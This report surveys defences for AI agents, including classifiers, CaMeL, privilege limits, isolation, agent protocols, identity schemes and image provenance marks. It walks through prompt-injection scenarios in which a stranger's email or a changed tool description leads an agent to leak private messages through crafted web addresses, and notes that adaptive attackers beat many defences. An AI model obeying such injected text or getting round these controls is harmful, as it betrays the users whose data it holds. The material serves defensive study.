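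A fixed rule can block an unknown address, but it can't determine whether a paragraph is a disguised command. For that, developers use probabilistic controls, mostly classifiers trained on known attacks. A classifier can check a model's input text, its output text, or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes in between.

Every action passes through the harness, so logs and checks fit naturally there. Some harnesses change the appearance of outside text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions. Others inspect the model's written reasoning for signs that it has adopted someone else's goal. Web links need a separate defence because an attacker can get an agent to put private data into a web address and open it, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. One safeguard stops agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public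 index, because an address made up to carry one person's private data won't be listed there.

The harness also manages memory. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers validate new information before an agent stores it for the long term, and keep earlier versions of the memory so that they can restore them. Tencent Cloud runs each session in its own virtual machine and erases the memory when the session ends. This should remove a false note about the accountant, but it also removes accurate notes the owner may want to keep.

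Some developers maintain directories of tools they have vetted. Users and companies can still add other tools, and can test them in a sandbox before allowing access to real data.

### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose a classifier stops 99% of injection attempts, and an attacker makes 100 attempts that are independent of one another. The chance that the classifier stops them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance that at least one gets through is:

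1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%

A hundred emails cost almost nothing to send. To bring the risk down to 1%, the classifier could miss only one attempt in 10,000:

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the attacker sends the same email 100 times, the classifier may well catch every copy, and the risk is much lower than 63%. But attackers can also learn from their failures. In research that two think tanks cited to the US government, attackers who adapted to the defence they faced beat many published defences, with success rates above 90% (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*).

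A second filter that catches 99% of attacks would also bring the miss rate to one in 10,000 if the two filters made unrelated mistakes, but they probably don't. If developers train both on the same known attacks, a new kind of attack may get past both.

A rule that the agent can write only to approved addresses works no matter how many times an attacker tries. The stranger's email may still mislead the model, but the agent cannot send the private messages to an unapproved address. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that agent security should not depend on detection alone. It is nearly as wary of relying only on fixed rules, since rules strict enough to be safe may prevent an agent from doing much.

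### How CaMeL keeps commands apart from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how these parts fit together. Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the time the dentist's clinic offered and put it in the calendar.

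1. The "privileged" model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted language similar to Python: fetch the clinic's latest email, extract the time, create a calendar entry.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records where its contents came from.
3. The "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the time. It has no access to tools.
4. Before creating the calendar entry, the interpreter checks the origin of each piece of data and whether the security policy allows that use of it.

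If the email also contains an instruction to forward bank statements, the quarantined model might try to follow it. But it can only return the wrong text where the program expects a time. The program has no line for forwarding mail, and the email can't add one.

A request to send a document to whatever address the email gives is harder to protect, because an attacker can redirect the document by changing the address, without changing the program. The interpreter keeps a record that the address came from outside and that the document is private, so the policy can block the message. Because ordinary software makes this check, the Frontier Model Forum counts CaMeL as a deterministic control.

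On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three other defences: tool filtering, which removes tools the task doesn't need; spotlighting, which marks outside text; and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the owner's request after the outside text. It describes the drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

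Benchmark results may overstate how well CaMeL works, because the tasks come with clear requests. If an owner says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", nobody can write the program before reading the email. Someone also has to write the security policies, and one that is too permissive will let data out. CaMeL controls where information goes but doesn't check whether it is true, so if the email gives false details of an appointment, those details go into the calendar.

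*Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses a further difficulty, which is protecting agents that pass work to each other. In its example, an attacker hides instructions in a database, and one agent passes them to another. The second agent needs to know which parts of the message originally came from outside, or the protection covers only the first agent.

### Giving up one of three abilities

The email attack works only if the agent reads text from a stranger, has access to private data, and can send information out. The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. A simpler proposed defence, which the brief traces to Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" from October 2025, is never to let an agent have all three at once.

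The brief suggests three ways to restrict the email agent. Each would make the attack harder or less damaging, but would also take away something the agent's owner probably wanted. The last column gives examples.

| What the owner restricts | How | What the owner might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | It misses the first message from a new customer |
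| Private data | The agent sees only part of the inbox | It can't answer a question about an older message |
| Outside communication | The agent writes only to approved recipients | The owner has to reply to everyone else |

These restrictions can still leave gaps. An attacker who breaks into the clinic's email account becomes a trusted sender. The rule mainly addresses data theft, so an agent that can't send anything out might still delete the whole inbox on a stranger's instructions. And if a company gives one agent the strangers' mail and another the private files, but lets the two exchange messages, the pair has all three abilities again. Casper and Mindermann cite Microsoft tests on networks of agents in which attacks passed unnoticed from one agent to the next.

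The Frontier Model Forum says the rule may suit riskier uses, and advises deployers to weigh the added security against the loss of usefulness. It also suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. This works well for one-off jobs but is inconvenient for recurring ones, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, which are a large part of why people want agents.

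### What companies told the US standards institute

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers what threatens agents and how to protect them, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Answers were due by 9 March. NIST (2026) said they would inform voluntary guidelines, so they are a fair indication of what the industry would like such guidelines to contain.

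Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, reviewed more than 80 substantive replies. They found a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the main threat and that defences inside the model aren't enough. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI search company Perplexity and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and control of the agent while it runs. Most also wanted NIST to extend its existing security guidance rather than start again.

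NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back their adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

Trade associations also support layered protections, as long as they remain voluntary. TechNet's *Comment RE NIST 2025 0035* (2026) recommends system instructions and attack testing for models, strict permissions for tools, and sandboxes for deployed agents. CCIA, another technology association, warns in its *Response to NIST RFI Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that calling a NIST standard voluntary will mean much in practice, because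 such standards tend to be used in government contracts, insurance terms and negligence cases, which leaves firms little choice but to follow them.

The replies have limits as a survey, because companies chose whether to answer and many sell what they recommend. Identity companies, for instance, want agents to have verifiable identities, and Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that several are promoting their own designs as the foundation. Wallsten and Oh Lam's review gives examples of each position but doesn't count how many of the 80 hold it. Still, rivals selling different products agree that a model's refusal is not a security control.

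### Where the large developers differ

Amazon puts this most strongly. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of the company's filing by its cloud division, AWS, argues that fixed controls outside the agent have to come first, because a developer can tell a model to respect a limit but can't rely on the model to enforce it. AWS says every exchange between the agent and the outside world should pass through a "security box", with classifiers as an addition. AWS's own product has a gateway that can check details of a tool call, such as the address on an email.

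Casper and Mindermann summarise points from the other four companies' filings, technical guides and product documents. The table combines these, so it shows what each company has emphasised, not its full position. A dash means their review describes no isolation method for that company.

| Company | Emphasis | How it isolates agents, or suggests doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fixed controls outside the agent first, classifiers second | Small virtual machines |
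| Anthropic | Agents may trust or persuade one another too easily | Limits on files and networks; a virtual machine or container for agents that operate a computer |
| Google | Permissions should change with the task and the user's intent | Secure hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing |
| Microsoft | Open-ended tests of behaviour; human review for higher-impact or uncertain actions | – |
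| OpenAI | Harm can come from the order and combination of tool calls | Containers in the cloud; operating system limits on a user's own computer |

Fixed rules may not be enough, for the reason OpenAI gives. Suppose an agent is allowed to read salary records, write summaries and post updates to a public project page. A rule that checks one action at a time would allow all three, but together they can publish everyone's pay. To detect this, a system has to track where the data came from, as CaMeL does, or assess what the summary says.

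In its filing, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all five companies belong, leans towards combining fixed controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", because traditional methods can govern an agent's surroundings but weren't designed for risks in the model and harness. Amazon disagrees mostly about which should come first. AWS expects that specialised AI agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules in its box, if experience shows that they work better.

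Companies disagree more concretely about isolation. A container separates one program from others on the same computer, but all the containers share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out of one container and reach the rest. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines for this reason in its filing. Virtual machines have usually been slower to start, but AWS reports that its small ones are as fast as containers. Tencent Cloud also gives each agent its own kernel. OpenAI uses containers in the cloud, and Anthropic accepts either in its advice for agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek adjusts the strength of isolation to the job.

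The choice matters most for agents that run code, since code can attack the kernel. It makes little difference to the email attack, because the agent must be able to read the inbox and send mail to do its job, even inside the strongest virtual machine.

### Who is responsible for what

Several parties could have prevented the theft of the owner's messages. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. It asks deployers (the companies that offer an agent to users) to provide sandboxes, minimal permissions, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. The websites and merchants that agents deal with may be able to check how much authority an agent has. Users decide what to connect an agent to, and the brief notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

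Casper and Mindermann divide the work a little differently. They say whoever controls the product should enforce isolation. If an AI company sells a finished email agent, the AI company is responsible. If a law firm builds its own agent on another company's model, the firm and its cloud provider are responsible. For testing, the model's developer attacks the model before release, the agent's developer keeps attacking the whole agent as it changes, and the deployer tests the particular tools it has connected.

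Their practical guidance on both subjects gives users no duties, which seems sensible for the email attack. A user can decline to connect a bank account, but can't inspect a model's training or spot text that an attacker has hidden. Asking the user to approve each message helps only while the user still reads the requests. With open-source agents such as OpenClaw, though, the user is often also the deployer, with no company to set up the sandbox.

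The definitions that organisations use for security incidents don't help settle who is responsible. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions in US federal law and NIST guidance don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes the harm. The email agent is one such case, because it was authorised to do everything it did.

### The Singapore Consensus

The NIST replies came mostly from American companies and associations. The Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all contributing in a personal capacity. A companion report reviews safeguards for agents under ten principles, including least privilege, resistance to attack, reliable records of what an agent did, and the ability to stop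 it partway through a task.

Least privilege is among the clearest areas of agreement. Singapore's guidance calls for it, an American consortium has proposed graded levels of trust for agents' tools, and China's industry ministry has told deployers to enforce it and not to run agents with administrator privileges. Leading laboratories have also independently converged on isolation. Agreement on resisting attacks is at an earlier stage. Industry guides now recommend testing attacks against the whole agent, not just its model, but Casper and Mindermann describe regulators as only "beginning" to treat this as a requirement. Safeguards for groups of agents are among the newest and least settled.

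The review identifies agreement by finding the same practice in several companies' documents, government frameworks or research papers. This is good evidence of what people recommend, but not of how many deployed agents have the safeguards or how many attacks the safeguards stop. The review also isn't fully independent of the NIST replies, because it draws on several of them and the Frontier Model Forum's executive director sat on its steering committee. Casper and Mindermann call the findings exploratory and the agreement thinner than in older fields of AI safety.

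They also leave out an agent that works as its engineers intended but pursues a harmful goal, since their safeguards are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. They do list a gap in how companies check tools. Companies currently treat a tool as fixed, but its owner can change the description that agents read, or the service behind it, at any time. A PDF converter that was harmless when a company vetted it in March could send agents hostile instructions in April.

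## Identity and common protocols for agents from different companies

A company can vet its own tools and limit its own agents, but those agents will also have to deal with other companies' agents. When a buyer's agent contacts a seller's agent, both must use the same message format, and each needs a way to find out whom the other represents. Rival developers now share several formats but are much further from agreeing on identity.

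The table lists four open standards that competitors share. The first three are protocols, meaning rules for exchanging messages, and the fourth, AGENTS.md, is a convention for writing instructions in a file.

| Standard | What it connects | First published | Where it went next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent and its tools or data | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation, December 2025 |
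| Agent2Agent (A2A) | One agent and another | Google, April 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A shopping agent, shops and payment firms | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance, April 2026 |
| AGENTS.md | A coding agent and the software project it works on | OpenAI with partners, August 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation, December 2025 |

A common protocol reduces the work of connecting agents. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), engineers previously had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks. Twenty agents, each built on a different framework, form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but with a common protocol each agent needs only one interface.

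### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier examples has to buy four office chairs from a furniture shop that has its own agent. It can spend at most €400, and the head of purchasing is on a flight. The payment steps follow AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

1. Before leaving, the head of purchasing signs two "open mandates", which set conditions on what the agent may buy and how it may pay. The signing happens on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so an agent without the matching secret key can't use a stolen copy.
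2. The agent checks the company's stock list through MCP, which carries its request to the inventory system and brings back the result.
3. The agent finds the shop's "agent card", a file that describes what the shop's agent can do and how to contact it. Through A2A it then asks for four chairs. This opens a task, which the shop's agent can mark as in progress, completed, rejected or waiting for authorization.
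4. The shop signs a checkout document for four chairs at €380. The purchasing agent signs "closed mandates" for this exact order. They include a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered the price.
5. The firm that holds the company's payment details checks the payment mandate against the €400 limit and releases a payment credential. The shop checks the other mandate against its own checkout, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order.
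6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the head of purchasing had been at a desk, they could have approved the final basket directly, and an ordinary online checkout would often have been enough.

None of the three protocols guarantees the quality of the chairs. MCP delivers whatever the inventory system returns, including a wrong number or, as with the PDF converter, a hostile instruction. An agent card is the shop's own description of its agent. *A2A v1.0*, the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for software developers, treats an unsigned card as little more than a suggestion, since an attacker can fake one. A signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest shop can sign a false description. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) points out that companies using A2A must add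 their own policy enforcement and auditing.

AP2 offers the strongest protection of the three because its designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software must do every check, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers. If a product page tricked the agent into ordering €900 of chairs, the payment check would reject the order. But an order of four flimsy chairs for €399 would pass if it met the conditions in the mandate.

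Reuse is another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a faulty agent might break that rule and send one mandate to several shops. As with per-order spending caps, the remedy is for whoever releases the payment credentials to keep a running record.

The mandates and receipts show what the buyer approved and what each party saw. They would help if the head of purchasing later disputed the order, but AP2 leaves disputes to others to handle. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover cases where a shopping agent passes its mandate to another agent, so it offers no standard way to apply the intersection rule to a chain of purchases.

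### AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions for coding agents working on a software project, such as which tests to run before changing the checkout page. It might affect how engineers build the shop's software, but it is not used in the sale. The instructions work only if the model follows them, so the file is not a deterministic control.

For *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) had three AI models each give 34 of these files a score out of five. The models looked for a definition of success, criteria for good work, limits on scope, rules for different kinds of data, and a final check. Of the 102 scores, 38 (37%) were below 2.5, which the study counts as incomplete. The highest-scoring file was Zietsman's own. The results depended heavily on which model did the scoring, since Claude scored half of the files below 2.5 and Gemini only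 15%.

Some AGENTS.md files contain the project's rules, while others only point to another file, and one pointed to a file that didn't exist. If AGENTS.md only points to another file, an agent that reads nothing else could start work without any rules.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers (programs that give agents access to a tool or data source) and over 60,000 projects using AGENTS.md. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP by then, which is good evidence that rivals had converged on it.

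Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members joined the Agentic AI Foundation at the platinum level, along with Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. The sixth, Meta, was not on the launch list. In February 2026 the foundation named David Nalley chair of its governing board and admitted 97 more members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It grew from 49 organisations at launch to 305 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

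The Agentic AI Foundation has grown from three projects to ten. A2A joined in August, and the foundation added four more in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic's Agent Skills packages instructions that an agent can load when it needs them, and OpenAI's Open Responses lets an application switch between different companies' models with little rewriting. Hugging Face contributed a system for building training environments, and Alibaba contributed sandbox software. The foundation therefore brings American and Chinese developers into the same technical work, unlike the Frontier Model Forum.

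Once a protocol moves to a foundation, its original owner can't unilaterally change the terms for everyone else. The company still has some influence, because its employees may still do the engineering. In October 2026, for example, MCP's lead maintainer was still an Anthropic employee.

Membership is also a poor measure of use. A2A has more than 150 backers, and the big cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it, yet Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only five of 22 AI firms use it. The protocol has also been changing. Ghumare warns in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that version 1.0, frozen in March 2026, made almost all the technical details in the previous year's guides wrong. The JavaScript software for that version took another four months.

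### How a site can tell whose agent it faces

A furniture shop dealing with a purchasing agent needs to know who sent it, what it may do, and whether the sender has since withdrawn permission. If the agent logs in with its owner's password, the shop can't tell any of this, because the agent looks like the owner. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, says that when an agent starts a transaction, the other side still has no reliable way to confirm who is behind it.

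Several proposals build on OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect an app to an existing account without giving the app the password. When an agent shops for a customer, the customer signs in on the shop's own page, and the shop gives the agent a token, a digital pass with set permissions. The shop can later cancel the token without locking out the customer.

Meta and the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, an agent can ask about stock as a guest and signs in only if it needs the customer's account. The customer then grants either read-only or write access, and finer limits are planned. So a customer who wants an agent to move a delivery date would have to grant write access, which might also let the agent cancel the order unless the shop has set its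 own limits.

Companies have a different problem when an agent acts for itself rather than for a particular customer. A firm with 1,000 agents wouldn't want an administrator to register each one with its accounting service. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026), whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that the accounting service decide once to trust the platform that runs the agents. The platform then signs a statement naming each agent, with an identifier that it never gives to another agent. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardised OAuth. It does not cover agents acting on behalf of a user.

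Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. Suppose the head of purchasing signs a mandate that lasts seven days and leaves the company after two. A shop that checks only the signature and the expiry date would accept the mandate for another five days. To prevent this, the shop would have to check an up-to-date list of cancelled mandates before each sale, and somebody would have to maintain that list. Prakash and colleagues note that the type of credential AP2 uses doesn't define a revocation process. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, which helps with a one-off purchase of chairs but is less useful for an agent that reorders paper every month.

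Other designs address different parts of the problem. Agent Name Service is a directory modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses, with certificates that tie an agent's name to its operator. MCP-I adds identity to MCP, so a service can check which person an agent represents and what that person delegated to it. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns a buyer's approval into signed evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that it can show each party only the details that party needs, so a shop and a bank would see different parts of the same approval. Agent passports, the portable credentials mentioned earlier, are more of a general idea, and several of these designs could supply them.

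| Design | What the site can learn | Main backers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Whose account it is, and whether the agent may make changes | Sierra and Meta, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart | Limits finer than read or write |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Which agent it is, and which platform runs it | Authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Agents acting for a user |
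| AP2 with Verifiable Intent | What the buyer approved | Google and Mastercard | Anything other than purchases |
| Agent Name Service | Who operates the agent | GoDaddy, which sells domain names | What a customer has allowed |
| MCP-I | Which person the agent represents, and what they delegated | Vouched, an identity-checking company | Services that don't use MCP |
| Agent passports | The agent's owner and limits | No single backer | What a passport must contain |

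Most of these designs address different questions, so a shop could reasonably use several. Even together, they wouldn't settle whether the shop should serve a particular agent. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the web's new identity layer will show who is visiting a site but not whether the site should let them in. For example, a reseller's agent could prove exactly who owns it and then buy every discounted chair before any other customer could buy one.

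### The US standards initiative

In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The same month, its cybersecurity centre proposed a project to test how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to their agents. NIST has also published a summary of the replies it received on agent security. It does not choose an identity design in any of these documents, so a shop that wants to accept agents today has to choose among the industry's own proposals.

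### Who profits from a standard

*Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) argues that whoever writes the rules for how agents deal with businesses will be well placed to charge for every transaction. An open standard is free to use, so the money would come from the services around it, such as the directory where agents find shops or the payment system. Most customers accept default settings, which gives power to whoever chooses them. A company that sees sessions across many shops would also learn about demand that no single shop can see.

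The World Economic Forum article cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030. A hypothetical 0.1% fee on the lower figure would bring in $3 billion.

The reply is that nobody can collect such a fee yet, because the market is still fragmented. Stripe and Shopify support both Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol and a rival that Visa runs, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). EMVCo, the technical body for payment cards, has published its own draft framework for agent payments. Google and Mastercard took their designs to the FIDO Alliance, which formed a working group in April on how agents prove who they are (FIDO Alliance, 2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are also trying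 to make competing payment protocols work together.

Fragmentation weakens the claim that one company has already won, but it does little to stop one from winning later. Companies like Stripe can back two protocols now and drop one when customers settle on the other. Kaushik also warns that competing protocols may come to represent consent in incompatible ways. If one counts delivery towards a €400 limit and another doesn't, the same approval allows different purchases at different shops. An independent owner for the text of a standard would help prevent such differences, but it would do less about Neely's concern, since a private company could still run the most popular directory.

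### When approved agents produce a forbidden result

A group of agents can do something their owners prohibit, even if every agent has a verified owner and stays within its permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that companies have to govern the whole system of agents because some failures don't exist in any single agent.

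Suppose a company forbids any employee or agent to both approve a new supplier and pay it, so that two parties have to judge every new supplier independently. One agent reads incoming mail and adds suppliers to a shared list. Another pays invoices from any supplier on the list. A fraudster sends a convincing invoice, and the mail agent adds the fraudster to the list. The payment agent then pays because the name is on the list, so only the mail agent has judged the supplier. Each agent does only what its profile allows, and the intersection rule doesn't apply because neither agent calls the other.

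This company can fix the problem because it controls both agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. It could, for instance, require a person to confirm each new supplier. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of an online marketplace, and each must rely partly on the others. In open environments, no common authority exists, and an organisation may have no way to correct the agents it deals with.

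Prices show how much harder the problem becomes between companies. Suppose one furniture shop's agent always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's agent always charges 10% more than the first shop because its chairs have better reviews. Each time both agents update, the rival's price is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089. A €100 chair then costs this much after ten rounds:

€100 × 1.089^10 ≈ €235

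Both rules look sensible when the other shop's price doesn't change, and each company would probably test its own agent under that condition. A fixed price ceiling would stop the spiral, but a shop that can't see the other's rule might not realise it needs one. The agents can also complete ten rounds before anyone notices. Afterwards, each shop's log would show its agent following an approved rule, so it would be hard to say which one was at fault.

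Reid and colleagues also warn that companies often run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once. Blocking one copy achieves little if its owner can start another, so they want an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for every agent.

These failures are still mostly a future concern. A2A's maintainers report that the protocol already runs in supply chains and financial services, but few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected agents to each other. A typical customer-service system passes a query once, with its full context, from one agent to a specialist, so misunderstandings are unlikely. The exceptions included coding agents that divide up a job, and office assistants that work for different people but affect one another through shared documents and calendars.

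## Images, audio and video: marking outputs and testing inputs

It is increasingly hard to judge by eye where a picture came from, but a newspaper can check its origin in a similar way to a shop checking a buyer's signed mandate to see what the buyer approved. If a chatbot writes that a bridge has collapsed, readers see only a claim, but a realistic generated photograph of the fallen bridge looks like a recording of the event. A generated voice can likewise pass for a relative on the phone.

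Images also cause problems as inputs. A filter that reads only text would let through the question "Should I take this on a plane?" whether the attached photo shows a sandwich or a gun. Companies have therefore worked on marking what models produce and on testing how models respond to text and images together, and have made more progress on marking.

### How C2PA records where a picture came from

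The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for provenance, meaning information about where content came from and how someone made or changed it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of the fallen bridge. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes "assertions", which are statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when.
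2. The software computes a hash of the picture, like the hash of the checkout document in an agent's purchase, and records it as another assertion. This ties the statements to one exact picture, since changing a single pixel changes the hash.
3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with OpenAI's secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which normally travels inside the picture file.
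4. A newspaper that receives the file runs a checker. It confirms that the signature belongs to a trusted signer, computes the hash again and compares the two. If anyone has altered the picture or an assertion, the check fails.

The check is deterministic. When it succeeds, OpenAI's verification service, for example, can report the signer, the model and the time of creation. But as with a shop's signed agent card, a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. A photographer could point a C2PA camera at a screen showing the fake bridge, and the resulting photograph would carry a valid signature.

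### Watermarks in the picture itself

An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but detection software can find. Because the mark is part of the image, deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. Google DeepMind's SynthID uses this kind of watermark for images and an inaudible version for sound.

The watermark usually carries less information than a manifest, and detecting it is less certain. OpenAI warns on its help page that compression, cropping, noise and format changes can degrade the watermark, and that an audio clip may be too short to check.

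According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding C2PA records to generated images in 2024 and SynthID watermarks in May 2026. It extended SynthID to audio in July and announced in October that it was expanding the work to text in the European Union.

### From ChatGPT to a social network

The table follows the bridge picture as its maker edits and shares it. Each row assumes that both marks were intact beforehand.

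| What happens | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The maker downloads the picture from ChatGPT | Intact | Intact |
| The maker crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor can add a new signed record with a new hash | May survive, but heavy editing can weaken it |
| The maker crops it in an editor without C2PA | Lost, or present but no longer matching the picture | May survive, but heavy editing can weaken it |
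| The maker takes a screenshot | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | May survive |
| The maker uploads it to a social network | Survives only if the network keeps the metadata | May survive, but compression can weaken it |

C2PA's guidance recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, so an editor doesn't need to sign every brush stroke, because signing takes work and a long chain of manifests is harder to check.

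OpenAI recommends using the two marks together because they fail in different ways. For example, a screenshot destroys the detailed record but may preserve the watermark. OpenAI doesn't say how often either mark survives, so a newspaper can't tell how often a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture would still have a detectable watermark.

A negative result proves very little, because the picture may come from another company's model or someone may have removed the marks. OpenAI's checker therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds no marks. A positive result also needs careful interpretation, since it indicates that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file. If someone used ChatGPT to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of the bridge, the result could carry the same marks as an entirely generated image.

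### Who adds the marks and who reads them

Cameras can also help by signing real photographs. Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to sign every photo, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers. Many genuine pictures still have no signature, so a missing signature is not evidence that a picture is fake.

Social networks label synthetic content inconsistently. For a March 2026 audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the overall results were "inconsistent and often underwhelming". An earlier Indicator audit of 516 posts, in October 2025, also found repeated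 failures on five major platforms.

These audits test several steps at once: the generator has to add a mark, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to read it and show a label. You can't tell from a missing label which step failed, but in one case the cause is fairly clear. IPTC, a standards body for news media, says that Meta AI marked its images with an IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used C2PA. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, so IPTC concludes that those three weren't checking its field.

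According to a news report carried by techyes, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta properly labelled only "a portion" of its own AI output.

### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

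Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission describes a deepfake as an image, audio clip or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-generated image of a real bridge collapsed into a river would qualify, so an advertising agency would have to label it. Someone who posted it as a joke would not, because the law excludes personal, non-professional use. The public would then depend on the hidden marks and on whether the platform chose to read them.

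The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Companies that sign its section for providers promise to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also forbid users to remove marks intentionally and offer a free way to detect their marks. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that currently fits the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it.

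Signatories also promise to preserve existing marks, where technically feasible, when their AI systems transform someone else's content. The promise would cover an AI editor that repaints the sky in a photo. It doesn't clearly cover a social network that strips the metadata when it compresses an upload, which is one of the main ways C2PA records are lost.

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories to the code as of 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 signed the labelling section, so 56 signed both (103 + 219 − 266). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list.

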